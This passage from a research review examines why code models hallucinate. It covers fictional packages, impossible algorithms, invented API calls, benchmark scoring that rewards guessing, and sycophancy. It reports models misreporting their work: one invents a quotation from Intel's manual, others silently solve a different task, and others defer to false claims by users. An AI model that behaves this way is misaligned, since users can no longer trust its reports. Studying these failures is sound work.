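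The length of the answers also suggests that the models treat a faulty problem much like an ordinary one until the user asks for a check. Without that instruction, Qwen3 models wrote answers to faulty problems that were only 4% to 6% longer than their answers to intact ones, compared with 43% to 48% longer when the instruction was included.

Factors other than size also matter. When told to check, GPT-4.1 found more faults than any Qwen3 model, but without that instruction it reported no more than the smallest one. The Qwen3 trend also depends on defining size as total parameters. The largest model uses 22 billion parameters per token, fewer than the dense 32B model, but did better on both measures.

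FPBench has two weaknesses that affect the gap it measures between ability and use. The first is that the prompted rate may be too high, because Li and colleagues told models to check for errors only when the problems were damaged. A model that complained about every problem when given this instruction would score 1.00. Giving the same instruction with intact problems would identify such a model, as solvable controls do.

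The unprompted rate, however, may make models look worse than they are. A model may infer a missing constant from the rest of the problem, or may have seen it in training, since both source collections are public. It can also ignore a misleading comment and follow the code. In each case it may write what the user wanted without mentioning the fault, which FPBench counts as a miss. An unprompted rate of 0.30 therefore doesn't mean that the other 70% of answers were hallucinations.

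These results may not carry over to nonexistent packages. A reader can often find a contradiction between a comment and a loop from the prompt alone, but cannot tell from the prompt whether a package exists. An instruction to check helps only if the model has some knowledge to check against.

Hedged compliance is a rough measure of how often models had such knowledge and wrote the code anyway. Dasu and colleagues found that 19% of hallucinations came with a warning. Combining their figures for behaviour and manifestation gives about 13% for semantic hallucinations, which are mostly missing packages and other entities, and about 25% for factual ones, which are mostly impossible algorithms. Most responses that use a nonexistent package therefore include no warning. But a model may have had such knowledge without adding a warning, and the behaviour labels behind these figures are the least reliable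 in the study.

### What grading rewards

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because guessing raises their benchmark scores. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 20% confident in its answer, its expected score is 0.2 points for guessing and zero for abstaining. Under this scoring, a model maximizes its expected score by never abstaining, however low its confidence.

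A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs *c* points and the model is right with probability *p*, the expected score from answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

The expected score is positive only when *p* is greater than *c* / (1 + *c*). With a penalty of 1 point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident, and the 20% guess now has an expected score of −0.6. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and setting the penalty at *t* / (1 − *t*), so that answering is worthwhile only when confidence exceeds *t*. A threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3 points (they print 2, but their formula gives 3), and 90% requires 9.

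"Why Language Models Hallucinate" checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, which asks for changes to real software projects and accepts a change if it passes the project's tests. Coding benchmarks of this kind also favor models that never object to a task, because every task has a solution and calling one impossible is always wrong.

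Requests that cannot be satisfied need a different remedy from ordinary uncertainty. A model asked to use a fictional package can answer correctly by saying that the package does not exist, rather than just admitting that it doesn't know. A benchmark could therefore reward such objections without having to penalize errors, by including some impossible tasks and giving a point for identifying them.

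Suppose a model assigns probability *q* to a task being impossible, and probability *s* to its code being right if the task is possible. Writing code has an expected score of (1 − *q*)*s*, and objecting has an expected score of *q*. Objecting scores better when *q* exceeds *s* / (1 + *s*). A model that solves 80% of possible tasks should therefore object once *q* exceeds about 44%. On a benchmark with only solvable tasks, it should never object.

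The argument is plausible, but it explains less about code than it appears to. Kalai and colleagues support it with a proof about the best strategy and a survey of benchmarks. Neither shows that scoring caused existing models to fabricate. Showing that would require training similar models under different scoring rules and comparing how often they fabricate. Benchmarks also affect a model only indirectly, when developers choose data and training methods to improve the model's score.

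The incentive is also the same for every kind of impossible request, so it can't by itself explain why larger models reject impossible algorithms much more often than fictional packages. If test scores were the only influence, models should attempt both. But MiniMax-M3 refused 60% of the trap requests and none of the controls, which suggests that it learned when to object from something else in its training. A fuller explanation would also have to include a difference in what the models know.

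The scoring also doesn't explain why so many hallucinations come without a caveat. Of the hallucinations that Dasu and colleagues recorded, 66% were confident fabrications. Automated tests give a model a reason to write the code, but they ignore the surrounding prose, so it could add a warning without lowering its score. The missing caveats are more likely to come from other training signals, or from the model having no doubt to report.

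Better tools wouldn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model with a search tool still gains by guessing when the search is inconclusive. This is less of a problem for package names, because a registry lookup usually gives a definite answer.

### Known and unknown names

A model can treat unfamiliar names differently only if some internal signal distinguishes them from familiar ones. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal in two sizes of Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google, and in Llama 3.1 8B. They tested basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

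A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to break each hidden state into a few active components out of many thousands. They compared how often each component was active on the last token of known and unknown names. Across all four types of entity, some components were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The components that distinguished them most clearly were in the middle layers. One component for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan", a misspelling of the basketball player Michael Jordan's name, and to an altered film title.

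To find out whether the model uses this signal, they changed it. Each component corresponds to a direction *d* in the space of hidden states, and adding a multiple of it strengthens the signal:

*x*_new = *x* + α*d*

Here *x* is the original hidden state and α sets the strength of the change. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made the 2B version of Gemma 2 refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could make the model refuse to answer about a famous player. Removing that direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" signal made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player it had otherwise declined to discuss.

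These interventions were strong, about twice the size of the hidden state, but strengthening randomly chosen components served as a comparison. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues found the directions with autoencoders trained on the base model, before it had learned to answer as an assistant. The same directions controlled refusals in the chat version, so post-training seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. Gemma 2's developers had included training examples that encourage refusals to reduce hallucinations, so some training rewards abstaining even though most benchmarks do not.

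This mechanism could fail on a fictional package in two ways. The package's name might not trigger the "unknown" signal because it consists of familiar parts, such as a popular framework's name followed by a common technical word. Or the signal might occur but have little effect, because post-training linked it to refusing factual questions but not coding tasks. The second possibility would fit the lower hallucination rates for requests worded as questions. Both explanations are speculative, because Ferrando and colleagues did not test software names.

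Other studies of hidden states address related questions but do not answer this one. *Structured but Silent* (2026) cites Healy and colleagues' finding that hidden states signal the risk of hallucination when a model selects a tool. The studies of code that *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) reviews look for syntax, information about identifiers, and signs that a program will be correct. *Pop Quiz! Do Pre-trained Code Models Possess Knowledge of Correct API Names?* (2023) had models fill in missing parts of real API names, which tests whether they know the right name but not whether they would reject a false one.

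Even a clear signal in the hidden states would not show that the model uses it. *From Brewing to Resolution* warns that an outside classifier may recover information that the rest of the model cannot decode. The steering experiments therefore matter more than the correlation between components and names.

An unfamiliar name may also belong to a real package. Suppose that 1% of the packages users ask about are fictional, and that a model fails to recognise all of these and 10% of the real ones. In 1,000 requests, 10 names would be fictional and 99 would be real but unfamiliar to the model, so only about 9% of the unfamiliar names would be fictional. Refusing them all would annoy many users with valid requests.

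Accepting such a name can therefore be reasonable, but inventing the package's functions and configuration options is not. If a package appears in neither the training data nor the prompt, the model has no information about its API, whether or not the package exists. The model could request the documentation, or report that it cannot confirm the name and suggest an alternative covered in its training data.

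### Deference to the user

A request that names a package also implies that the package exists. Models may accept this because of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users that they acquire in training. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. In an experiment that closely resembles naming a nonexistent package in a request, they chose 15 famous poems that each assistant could attribute correctly, then wrote 300 prompts that credited the poems to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis. The assistants often repeated the false attribution without correcting it.

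In another experiment, suggesting a wrong answer reduced accuracy by up to 27%, even though the user added that they were really not sure. GPT-4 was the most robust of the five models.

Human feedback may encourage this. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for helpfulness, and described the differences within each pair using 23 features. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred, although the effect of any single feature was at most about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers, so these two preferences conflict when the user is wrong.

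More recent evidence also points to post-training, at least for one form of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 saved versions of open models from different stages of training. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained version. When the objection named an alternative, most post-trained models abandoned firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. A planted package name differs because the false claim comes in the first message, before the model has given an answer. The result about objections may not apply there, since Yao and colleagues found two sycophantic behaviours with different origins.

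The framing results of Dasu and colleagues only weakly support deference as an explanation. If models were deferring to authority, a request passed on from a tech lead should have one of the highest hallucination rates. Its rate was 0.56, close to the overall average of 0.54 and below that of a bare command. Whether a request sounds like settled work seems to matter more than who wants it done, although this comparison has the same limits as the other framing results.

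Deference is also hard to tell from ignorance by looking at the output. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found it difficult to distinguish from related behaviours. A model that writes code for a fictional package may doubt the name but go along with the user, or it may take the name to be real. The poem experiment avoids this problem by first establishing that the assistant knows the truth.

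The same could be done for packages. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) describes a procedure called Chain-of-Confirmation, in which a model must answer yes or no to whether a package exists in a given registry before it writes the code again. To test for deference, researchers could ask about each planted name in one conversation and request code that uses it in another. If the model answers that the package doesn't exist but writes the code anyway, a lack of knowledge can't be the reason. If it answers that the package exists, discouraging deference won't help, and the model needs access to the registry. Including real but obscure packages would show whether a "no" reflects knowledge or only a tendency to reject unfamiliar names.

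## How models recognise or miss an impossible algorithm

A model needs to know what is in a package registry to reject a fictional package, but it may be able to reject an impossible algorithm from the request alone, because the wording sometimes implies that no code can work. Two requests in the benchmark by Dasu and colleagues illustrate this, one for an exact counter and one for a consensus module.

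### Exact counting in constant memory

Suppose a program for counting the distinct elements in a stream has *b* bits of memory. The memory can be in at most 2ᵇ states, and its current state is the only record the program has of the elements it has read.

Suppose also that *n* different values could turn up in the stream. The values seen so far then form one of 2ⁿ possible sets. If *n* is greater than *b*, there are more sets than states, so two different sets, A and B, must leave the memory in the same state. The program will then give a wrong answer for at least one of them:

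- If A and B differ in size, the program reports the same count for both.
- If they are the same size, A contains some value that B lacks. Let that value come next in the stream. The true count stays the same after A and rises by one after B, but the program starts from the same state and reads the same value, so it again reports the same count for both.

Exact counting therefore needs at least *n* bits, one for each value that might appear. A single byte has 256 states, too few to distinguish the 512 sets that nine possible values can form. This limit holds however the program uses its memory, so a better hash function or data structure can't lower it.

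A stream of 32-bit integers has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so in practice a table with one bit for each value is enough for an exact count. The table takes up 512 megabytes however long the stream is, which is constant memory in a sense, although it is also the amount that the argument requires. A response that explained this would be defensible, unlike one that promised an exact count in a few kilobytes.

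### Agreement when one computer may crash

In a consensus protocol, several computers each propose a value, say 0 or 1. Every computer that doesn't crash must eventually decide on a value, no two may decide differently, and the value must be one that a computer proposed. On an asynchronous network, the computers cannot tell whether a silent one has crashed or is only slow. Under the FLP theorem, no deterministic protocol can guarantee these three requirements on such a network if even one computer may crash.

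The proof imagines an adversary who controls the delays and tries to keep the outcome open forever. It has two steps:

1. Some starting point leaves the outcome open. If every computer proposes 0, the result must be 0, and if every computer proposes 1, it must be 1. Now change the proposals from 0 to 1, one computer at a time. If every starting point had a fixed outcome, then at some point changing a single proposal would flip the result. But that computer might crash before it sends anything. The others would then receive exactly the same messages in both cases and would have to reach the same decision, which is a contradiction.
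2. The adversary can keep it open. For the outcome to become fixed, one computer would have to take a decisive step, such as receiving a particular message. If that computer falls silent at that moment, the others have no way to find out which way the step went, and they can't wait, because it may have crashed. A correct protocol therefore can't depend on such a step, and the adversary can always find an order of delivery that avoids one. Every message arrives in the end, but the computers never decide.

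Real systems work around this impossibility by relaxing a requirement. Raft never lets two computers decide differently, but it makes progress only while messages arrive reasonably promptly. Other protocols make random choices and reach a decision with probability 1.

The benchmark's request is looser than the theorem. The request is for a module that "guarantees agreement", and it doesn't mention termination or exclude random choices, though the judge's memo depends on both conditions. A model that supplied Raft and accurately described its limits would arguably have given a good answer. A model therefore needs to know when an impossibility result applies as well as that it exists.

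### Unproven is not impossible

A fast 3-SAT solver is a different case. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. It is easy to write a correct program that tries every assignment, but it would be slow, since 100 variables have about 10³⁰ assignments.

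Nobody has found a method that runs in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length. Whether one exists is the open P versus NP problem. The accurate response is that no such algorithm is known. A model could also offer an ordinary solver that handles many large formulas quickly but isn't guaranteed to run in polynomial time. A model that calls the task mathematically impossible also makes a false claim, although the benchmark would presumably count its answer as a refusal.

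A vertex cover is a set of nodes in a network that touches every link, and an algorithm with an approximation factor of 1.5 always finds one at most 1.5 times the smallest possible size. Even if P and NP differ, the known proofs rule out polynomial-time algorithms for general networks only for factors below about 1.41. Ruling out 1.5 takes a further unproven assumption, the unique games conjecture. Dasu and colleagues list the 1.5 algorithm as an absolute hallucination, one that violates a permanent truth, but it belongs with 3-SAT because its impossibility depends on unproven assumptions.

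Rahman, Kundu and colleagues (2024), in *Code Hallucination*, gave ChatGPT this task without a time limit, so a program that tried every set of nodes would have solved it. ChatGPT instead returned a fast greedy program and claimed a factor of 1.5. The program looks for a link where neither end has been chosen and takes both ends. On a network of two nodes joined by one link, it picks both nodes where one would do, giving a factor of 2. ChatGPT acknowledged the mistake only when the researchers questioned the factor, and it still went on to list steps for achieving 1.5.

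### What the theoretical family contains

Only some of the requests in the benchmark's theoretical impossibility family are impossible because of a theorem. The family's eight subcategories differ in why a request is impossible, so they also differ in what a model has to know to recognise the problem.

| Source of the problem | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Mostly a proven or suspected limit | Complexity and approximation claims, distributed systems, machine learning, formal verification |
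| A conflict within the request | Contradictory constraints |
| Facts about technology and practice | Hardware assumptions, security myths |
| An invented name | Fictional algorithms |

One of the contradictory requests involves two locks, A and B, which programs use to stop several threads from changing the same data at once. All threads must take the locks in the same global order, but one thread must take A before B and another must take B before A. A careful reader can find this contradiction without knowing any theory. The hardware assumptions depend on what manufacturers guarantee, and those guarantees could change with a future processor.

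The fictional algorithms are most similar to the fictional packages. One prompt names a nonexistent variant of breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a network outwards from a starting node. The search itself is possible, and a textbook implementation would work, so the only fault is the name. To notice it, the model must recognise that nobody has described an algorithm with that name, and there is no registry of algorithms to check.

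The 17 models hallucinated in 1,045 of their 2,006 responses to this family, or 52%. The combined rate for complexity claims, machine-learning limits and security myths was 42%. Each subcategory has between 6 and 20 prompts, so the other five subcategories must average between 54% and 63%. The best-known limits seem to be the easiest to recognise, though these averages don't separate the fictional names from the rest.

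Dasu and colleagues found a wide gap between small and large models in every theoretical subcategory, including fictional algorithms. Size helps much less with invented npm packages, so the larger models' failures there can't be explained just by the names being invented. The difference may be because there are far fewer well-known algorithms than packages, and textbooks discuss them at length, so an unfamiliar algorithm name is better evidence that something is wrong. Large models are still not reliable at this, and one fictional algorithm fooled all 17 models.

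### Recalling a limit or working it out

Larger models could be better at rejecting impossible algorithms partly because textbooks, lecture notes and forum answers repeatedly explain that the famous limits cannot be beaten. In contrast, people rarely write that a particular package does not exist.

A single limit also rules out many different requests. The argument about memory states, for example, shows that no lossless compression can shrink every input. There are 2ⁿ files of *n* bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so at least two files would compress to the same result, and no program could restore both. Learning that one npm package name is fictional, by contrast, doesn't help a model recognise another. A model may also be able to derive a limit that was absent from its training data.

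The benchmark can't distinguish a model that remembers the theorem from one that reconstructs the proof, because both would refuse. The results do suggest that the models aren't just objecting to certain keywords, since they almost never refused the solvable controls, which share much of the vocabulary of the impossible requests. But some controls also contain a strong hint. For example, the consensus control mentions timeouts and Raft, which practically identifies the solution.

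A harder test would describe the same impossibility without its usual vocabulary. For example, it could ask how a guard with only ten light switches can keep an exact count of the different people who enter a museum. A model that relied on recall should do much worse on this version than on the original. Another test would use requests that sound impossible but aren't. Rahman and colleagues made one such request, for code that multiplies two *n* × *n* matrices in time proportional to *n*⁵, far slower than the usual *n*³. Microsoft Copilot called this infeasible, although adding loops that do nothing would slow the program down as required.

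Newly generated problems would also help, because a model cannot have memorised the answers. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) uses newly generated logical formulas of up to 140 variables, with 70 formulas at each size. At the chosen ratios of 3.5 to 4.0, most formulas are satisfiable. A model that always guesses "satisfiable" would therefore score well overall while missing every formula that has no solution, so the experiment separately measures how well models detect unsatisfiable formulas as size increases.

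Evidence of recall is clearer for ordinary programming tasks. *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks* (Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 20 old problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, and 20 published there in March 2025, after all five models had been released. It damaged the text of each problem with typing errors, deleted words or truncation, at ten levels of severity.

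At a severity of 0.3, performance fell by 5% on the old problems and 49% on the new ones. Above 0.7, the models solved none of the new problems in 900 attempts but solved old ones 122 times. Four researchers who looked at samples thought no coding task was solvable above 0.5. The models must have identified many of the old problems from fragments and supplied solutions they had learned. The same procedure would work on impossible requests. If a model still objected to a consensus request after most of the words that make it impossible were removed, it would be recalling the theorem.

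Model size seems to improve derivations less than final answers, at least in mathematics. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models found the right final answer and whether the steps leading to it were also sound. Final-answer accuracy rose steadily with model size, but the score that also required sound steps levelled off. Logical gaps were the most common fault in the steps, with an average failure rate of 85% across models.

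Something similar could be happening with impossible algorithms, since Dasu and colleagues score only the objection, not the argument for it. A larger model might learn to name the right limit much faster than it learns to prove it. This makes little difference to a user whose request is a well-known impossibility, but it would matter a good deal to one whose requirements conflict in a way nobody has written about.

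### Code that runs and claims that are false

When a model fails to recognise that an algorithm is impossible, the toolchain rarely catches the error. Of the 1,045 hallucinations in the theoretical family, 80% were factual, meaning the code could run and only the claims about it were false. Another 15% contained no code, and 4% were semantic, meaning the code relied on something nonexistent. By contrast, hallucinations about nonexistent entities were 77% semantic and 18% factual. In those factual cases, the model typically wrote ordinary code under the fictional name, so a registry check would find nothing wrong.

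One request was for code that relies on a processor writing 64 bytes atomically, so that other cores see either the whole write or none of it. The write also had to be visible to every core without a fence, an instruction that controls the order in which memory operations take effect. Sixteen of the 17 models accepted these requirements. gpt-oss-120b invented a quotation from Intel's manual saying that such a write "is guaranteed to be atomic on all current Intel-64 processors", then relied on that guarantee to build a ring buffer, a queue that cores share, without locks. If a write is split, a reader may receive half of an old record and half of a new one. Such faults depend on timing, so a short test can easily miss them.

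The fictional algorithm that fooled all 17 models was a string-search index that supposedly takes constant space. gpt-oss-120b described it in the style of a research paper and attributed it to a mixture of real and invented authors. It redefined constant space to exclude the stored bits, which makes the claim nearly empty, because a counter of distinct values that stores every value it has seen would also use constant space under that definition.

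A passing test can make a false claim more convincing. When Rahman and colleagues requested the slow matrix multiplication, Google's Gemini added two loops, with counters *l* and *m* that start at zero, and multiplied every product by *l* × *m*. For 2 × 2 matrices, the size Gemini used in its example, these factors add up to 1, so the result is correct. For 3 × 3 matrices they add up to 9, so every entry is nine times too large. A perfect debugger could fix this, so it is an error rather than a hallucination, but a user who ran only the supplied example would have seen nothing wrong in either case.

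### Solving a different problem

Many impossible requests resemble a problem with a well-known solution, and a model can solve that problem instead without saying so. Task substitution made up 13% of all hallucinations in the benchmark, and 88% of the substitutions were factual. The code itself may be good, and most of these responses would be useful if the model disclosed the change.

Substitution also happens when the original task is solvable. Rahman and colleagues took a LeetCode problem about merging sorted lists and changed only the required output, to "return 5 in a list". Copilot explained how to merge the lists, then just returned the number 5. GPT-4 wrote a program meant to merge them, discard the four smallest values and return the fifth, but it failed with an error. The program's variable and class names matched LeetCode's template, and Rahman and colleagues suspect overfitting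 to the training data, though GPT-4 may have been trying to interpret an odd instruction.

Sendyka and colleagues found a more clear-cut case. A well-known LeetCode problem gives two sorted arrays and requires the single median of all their values. The researchers wrote a similar-looking task that requires the median of each array separately and doesn't mention sorting. This is easier, since a program only has to sort each array and take the middle. All five models returned code for the LeetCode problem instead.

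This was one prompt, written to mislead. It kept the original's list of constraints and contained an unfinished sentence about running time, so a model might reasonably have taken it for a garbled copy of the famous problem. The models tested, which included DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o-mini, also date from early 2025 or before. Only 5% of responses to the plainly worded twists in the 2026 benchmark were hallucinations. Models now seem to notice a changed requirement fairly well when the problem still has a solution, but they are much worse at noticing when a requirement makes the problem unsolvable.

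### Knowing that a task is infeasible and saying so

A model may also recognise that a task is impossible and attempt it anyway. *Defining Boundaries* (Zhang, Xu and Cai, 2024) had models rate their confidence that tasks were feasible, including tasks that a text-only model cannot carry out, such as changing a car tyre or booking a flight. GPT-4 would rate a randomly chosen feasible task higher than a randomly chosen infeasible one about 97% of the time.

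The researchers also gave models infeasible tasks without hinting that they might be infeasible. GPT-4o had the highest refusal rate, at only 58.5%. The two figures come from different models and different sets of tasks, and the researchers counted refusals by searching for keywords, so the size of the gap is uncertain. None of the tasks required something that a theorem rules out. Still, the result resembles the one for faulty programming problems, where models found many more faults when told to look for them.

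Studies of unsolvable mathematics problems find a similar gap within models. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) identifies two directions in a model's hidden states, one for whether the model detects that a problem is unsolvable and one for whether it will state this. The final response usually follows the second direction.

Better mathematical performance does not necessarily close the gap between a model's internal signal that a problem is unsolvable and the answer it gives. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) tested models on paired solvable and unsolvable problems in English, French and Greek. The internal signal was largely the same across languages. In languages with more training data, such as English, the models reasoned better but their answers reflected the signal less faithfully. The study compared languages rather than model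 sizes, so it is only a reason not to assume that reasoning and faithfulness improve together.

Stronger code models do seem to notice suspect requests more often. In the two oldest models that Dasu and colleagues tested, CodeLlama 7B and CodeGemma 7B, 4% of hallucinations came with a warning, compared with 29% in the three models with the lowest hallucination rates. Dasu and colleagues interpret this as two stages of learning, in which a model first learns to notice that a request is suspect and only later learns to act on it. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from behaviour labels and a comparison between different models, since nobody followed a single model through training.

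Software agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, face the same problem of when to stop. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) found that agents often carried on with tasks that the available tools could not complete, and that open Qwen models did so more than models available only through a paid API. Dasu and colleagues also distinguish their work from ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark of coding tasks whose specifications conflict with their tests.

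Training on unsolvable problems can matter more than size. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach two small Qwen3 models (1.7B and 4B parameters) to give a set response when a problem has no solution. The 4B model detected 87.5% of the unsolvable problems, more than the much larger DeepSeek and Gemini models in the comparison. The comparison favoured the 4B model because it had trained on the same collection of problems, UnsolvableQA, and had learned the expected response. The result shows that a 4B model can learn to detect unsolvable problems, but it does not show that the same model would recognise that a requested consensus module or an exact counter in constant memory is impossible.

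## Invented API calls, training frequency and documentation

A model has to remember, guess or look up whether a library contains a particular function, because it can't deduce this. The same is true of whether a package exists, but function calls are easier to study because researchers can count how often a real function appears in public code and check whether models do better on the common ones.

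*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) did this with CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 short Python tasks that use Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud libraries. Each prompt imports a library and sets up a client object, then a comment describes the next step, such as deleting stored files. The prompt ends just before the call, and the model writes the rest.

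To score a call, the benchmark builds a stub, an empty function with the same name and required and optional arguments as the real one. The call is valid if Python can bind it to the stub, meaning the name is right, no required argument is missing and no argument is made up. The benchmark doesn't contact the cloud service, so a call with correct argument names but nonsensical values would still pass.

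Jain and colleagues counted how often each function's name appears in the relevant files of The Stack v2, a large public collection of code. They call a function rare if it appears at most 10 times, medium if it appears 11 to 100 times, and frequent above that. The published percentages imply 267 rare, 150 medium and 205 frequent tasks. The count is only a proxy for what most of the models saw in training, because StarCoder2 was trained on The Stack v2 but other developers used their own data.

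### Size and frequency

CloudAPIBench includes four families of open models, so one can compare models of different sizes from the same developer. The table shows the smallest and largest model of each family, along with GPT-4o.

| Model | Frequent | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekCoder 1.3B | 79% | 23% | 5% |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 90% | 70% | 35% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 84% | 37% | 12% |
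| StarCoder2 15B | 89% | 57% | 25% |
| CodeGemma 2B | 80% | 27% | 4% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 88% | 53% | 12% |
| Granite-Code 3B | 83% | 45% | 17% |
| Granite-Code 20B | 88% | 69% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 79% | 39% |

Increasing model size helps most with functions of medium frequency. From 1.3B to 33B, DeepSeekCoder gains 47 points on these, 30 on rare functions and 11 on frequent ones, where it had little room to improve. The larger model still fails on about two thirds of the rare calls.

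Frequency can outweigh a large difference in model size. The 1.3B model does better on frequent functions than the 33B model does on medium-frequency ones, and about as well as GPT-4o does on medium-frequency ones.

General programming skill doesn't close the gap either. GPT-4o solved 90% of the HumanEval problems and DeepSeekCoder 33B solved 52%, but on rare calls they were only four points apart. That difference is ten tasks out of 267 and could easily be chance.

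For the largest model in each family and GPT-4o, 53% to 59% of the failures on rare functions were calls to functions that don't exist. Another 24% to 35% named the right function but got its arguments wrong, and the remaining 11% to 17% used a real function that does something else. Jain and colleagues call all of these API hallucinations. Under the debugger test, leaving out a required argument is an ordinary error, so the benchmark's failure rates overstate hallucination in that narrower sense.

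The invented calls tend to be plausible. In one task, the comment described getting the latest upgrade details of a deployment, and the correct function was `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. CodeGemma 7B wrote `get_latest_upgrade_details`, which paraphrases the comment in the library's naming style, so a developer reading the code would have little reason to doubt it.

### Supplying the missing information

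A model might fail on rare functions because it doesn't know them, or because it can't handle unfamiliar code. To separate these explanations, Jain and colleagues varied how much information about the correct function they put in StarCoder2 3B's prompt.

| Information supplied | Valid calls, all tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 41.8% |
| Name | 52.7% |
| Name and description | 53.2% |
| Name and list of arguments | 86.8% |
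| Name, description and arguments | 87.1% |
| Full documentation | 88.8% |

When given the name and argument list, which averaged about 53 tokens, the 3B model more than doubled its score. GPT-4o scored 66.4% without help. A small model therefore has most of the skill these calls require but lacks the information.

The comparison favours the small model, because it was given the name of the right function and only had to copy it and fill in the arguments. Even so, almost half the calls failed. This suggests that the breakdown of failures understates how often models don't know the arguments, because when a model invents a function, the call doesn't show whether it knew the real function's arguments.

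Real retrieval systems sometimes fetch the wrong page. Jain and colleagues simulated this with a retriever that supplied one document and was right half the time. They also tried a selective version, which fetched documentation only if the model's first attempt named a function missing from an index of real ones, or if the model was unsure of the name. The measure of confidence was the lowest probability that the model gave to any token in the name, with a threshold of 0.8. The results for GPT-4o were:

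| Functions | No documentation | Always retrieved | Retrieved selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 94% | 55% | 94% |
| Medium | 79% | 53% | 82% |
| Rare | 39% | 48% | 55% |
| All | 66% | 51% | 75% |

With constant retrieval, GPT-4o scores close to 50% at every frequency, roughly what a model would score if it always used the function in the document, whether or not that function suited the task. Constant retrieval also lowered the largest open models' scores on frequent functions, but only by 18 to 26 points. GPT-4o had the most knowledge to draw on, but its score fell the most, perhaps because it follows instructions more closely. Models similarly accept fictional packages named in a prompt.

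Selective retrieval works because models tend to be less confident in a function's name when the call is wrong, a pattern found across several models. GPT-4o triggered a lookup on 51% of the rare tasks but only 3% of the frequent ones. Some of those lookups came from the index check, which doesn't depend on the model's confidence, but low confidence does seem to be a usable sign that a model is guessing.

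### Why absence is hard to learn

People rarely write that a particular function doesn't exist, so a model has to infer this from the lack of any mention of it. That lack is only evidence if people would have written about the function had it existed.

Suppose that mentions of a real function occur at random, with an average of *m* in a corpus. The chance that the corpus never mentions it is e⁻ᵐ, which is 0.7% for *m* = 5 and 61% for *m* = 0.5. A function's absence from the corpus is therefore good evidence that it doesn't exist if its library is heavily used, but very little evidence if the library is obscure. In practice, mentions cluster in a few projects, so real functions are missing more often than this formula implies.

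A single mention of a function in the training data is not much more useful to a model than no mention. It may be a typo, a private helper function or a name from an old version, and one exposure leaves a faint trace in the weights. The model can therefore barely distinguish a real function that appeared once from a plausible one that nobody wrote. No general rule separates real function names from unreal ones, because the real names are just the ones somebody chose.

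### Facts seen once

Kalai and colleagues, who explain why models guess by looking at how they are graded, also have a statistical argument for how often models will be wrong. It builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed.

Suppose a small corpus contains 1,000 calls to library functions:

- 40 functions appear 20 times each, which makes 800 calls.
- 25 functions appear 4 times each, which makes 100 calls.
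- 100 functions appear once each, which makes 100 calls.

Of the 1,000 calls, 100 use a function that appears in none of the other 999. A call left out at random therefore has a 10% chance of using a function missing from the rest, so about 10% of future calls should also use functions that the corpus doesn't contain. Even a model that remembered all 165 functions perfectly would encounter these unseen functions.

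Kalai and Vempala first applied the estimate to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The later version adds prompts and the option of answering "I don't know". It assumes arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, where each question has one correct answer that nobody could work out from the others. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate of a base model (one that has only been through pretraining) is then at least:

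*s* − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. *W* is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, and *N* is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, or how much the model's probabilities differ from the training data at a certain threshold.

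The formula gives no useful limit for the corpus of 1,000 calls because the third term is about 2.4. With 100 million examples, the same singleton rate of 10%, at least 1,000 wrong answers to each question and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is 0.10 − 0.002 − 0.015, or about 8%.

The formula doesn't include the number of parameters. A larger model can memorize more of its training data, but it can't memorize a function that the data doesn't contain. More training data can help if it lowers the singleton rate.

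This fits function calls less well than birthdays because libraries follow naming conventions, so a model can sometimes guess a function it has never seen. That may be how models got some of the rare calls in CloudAPIBench right. The conventions also make wrong guesses look convincing.

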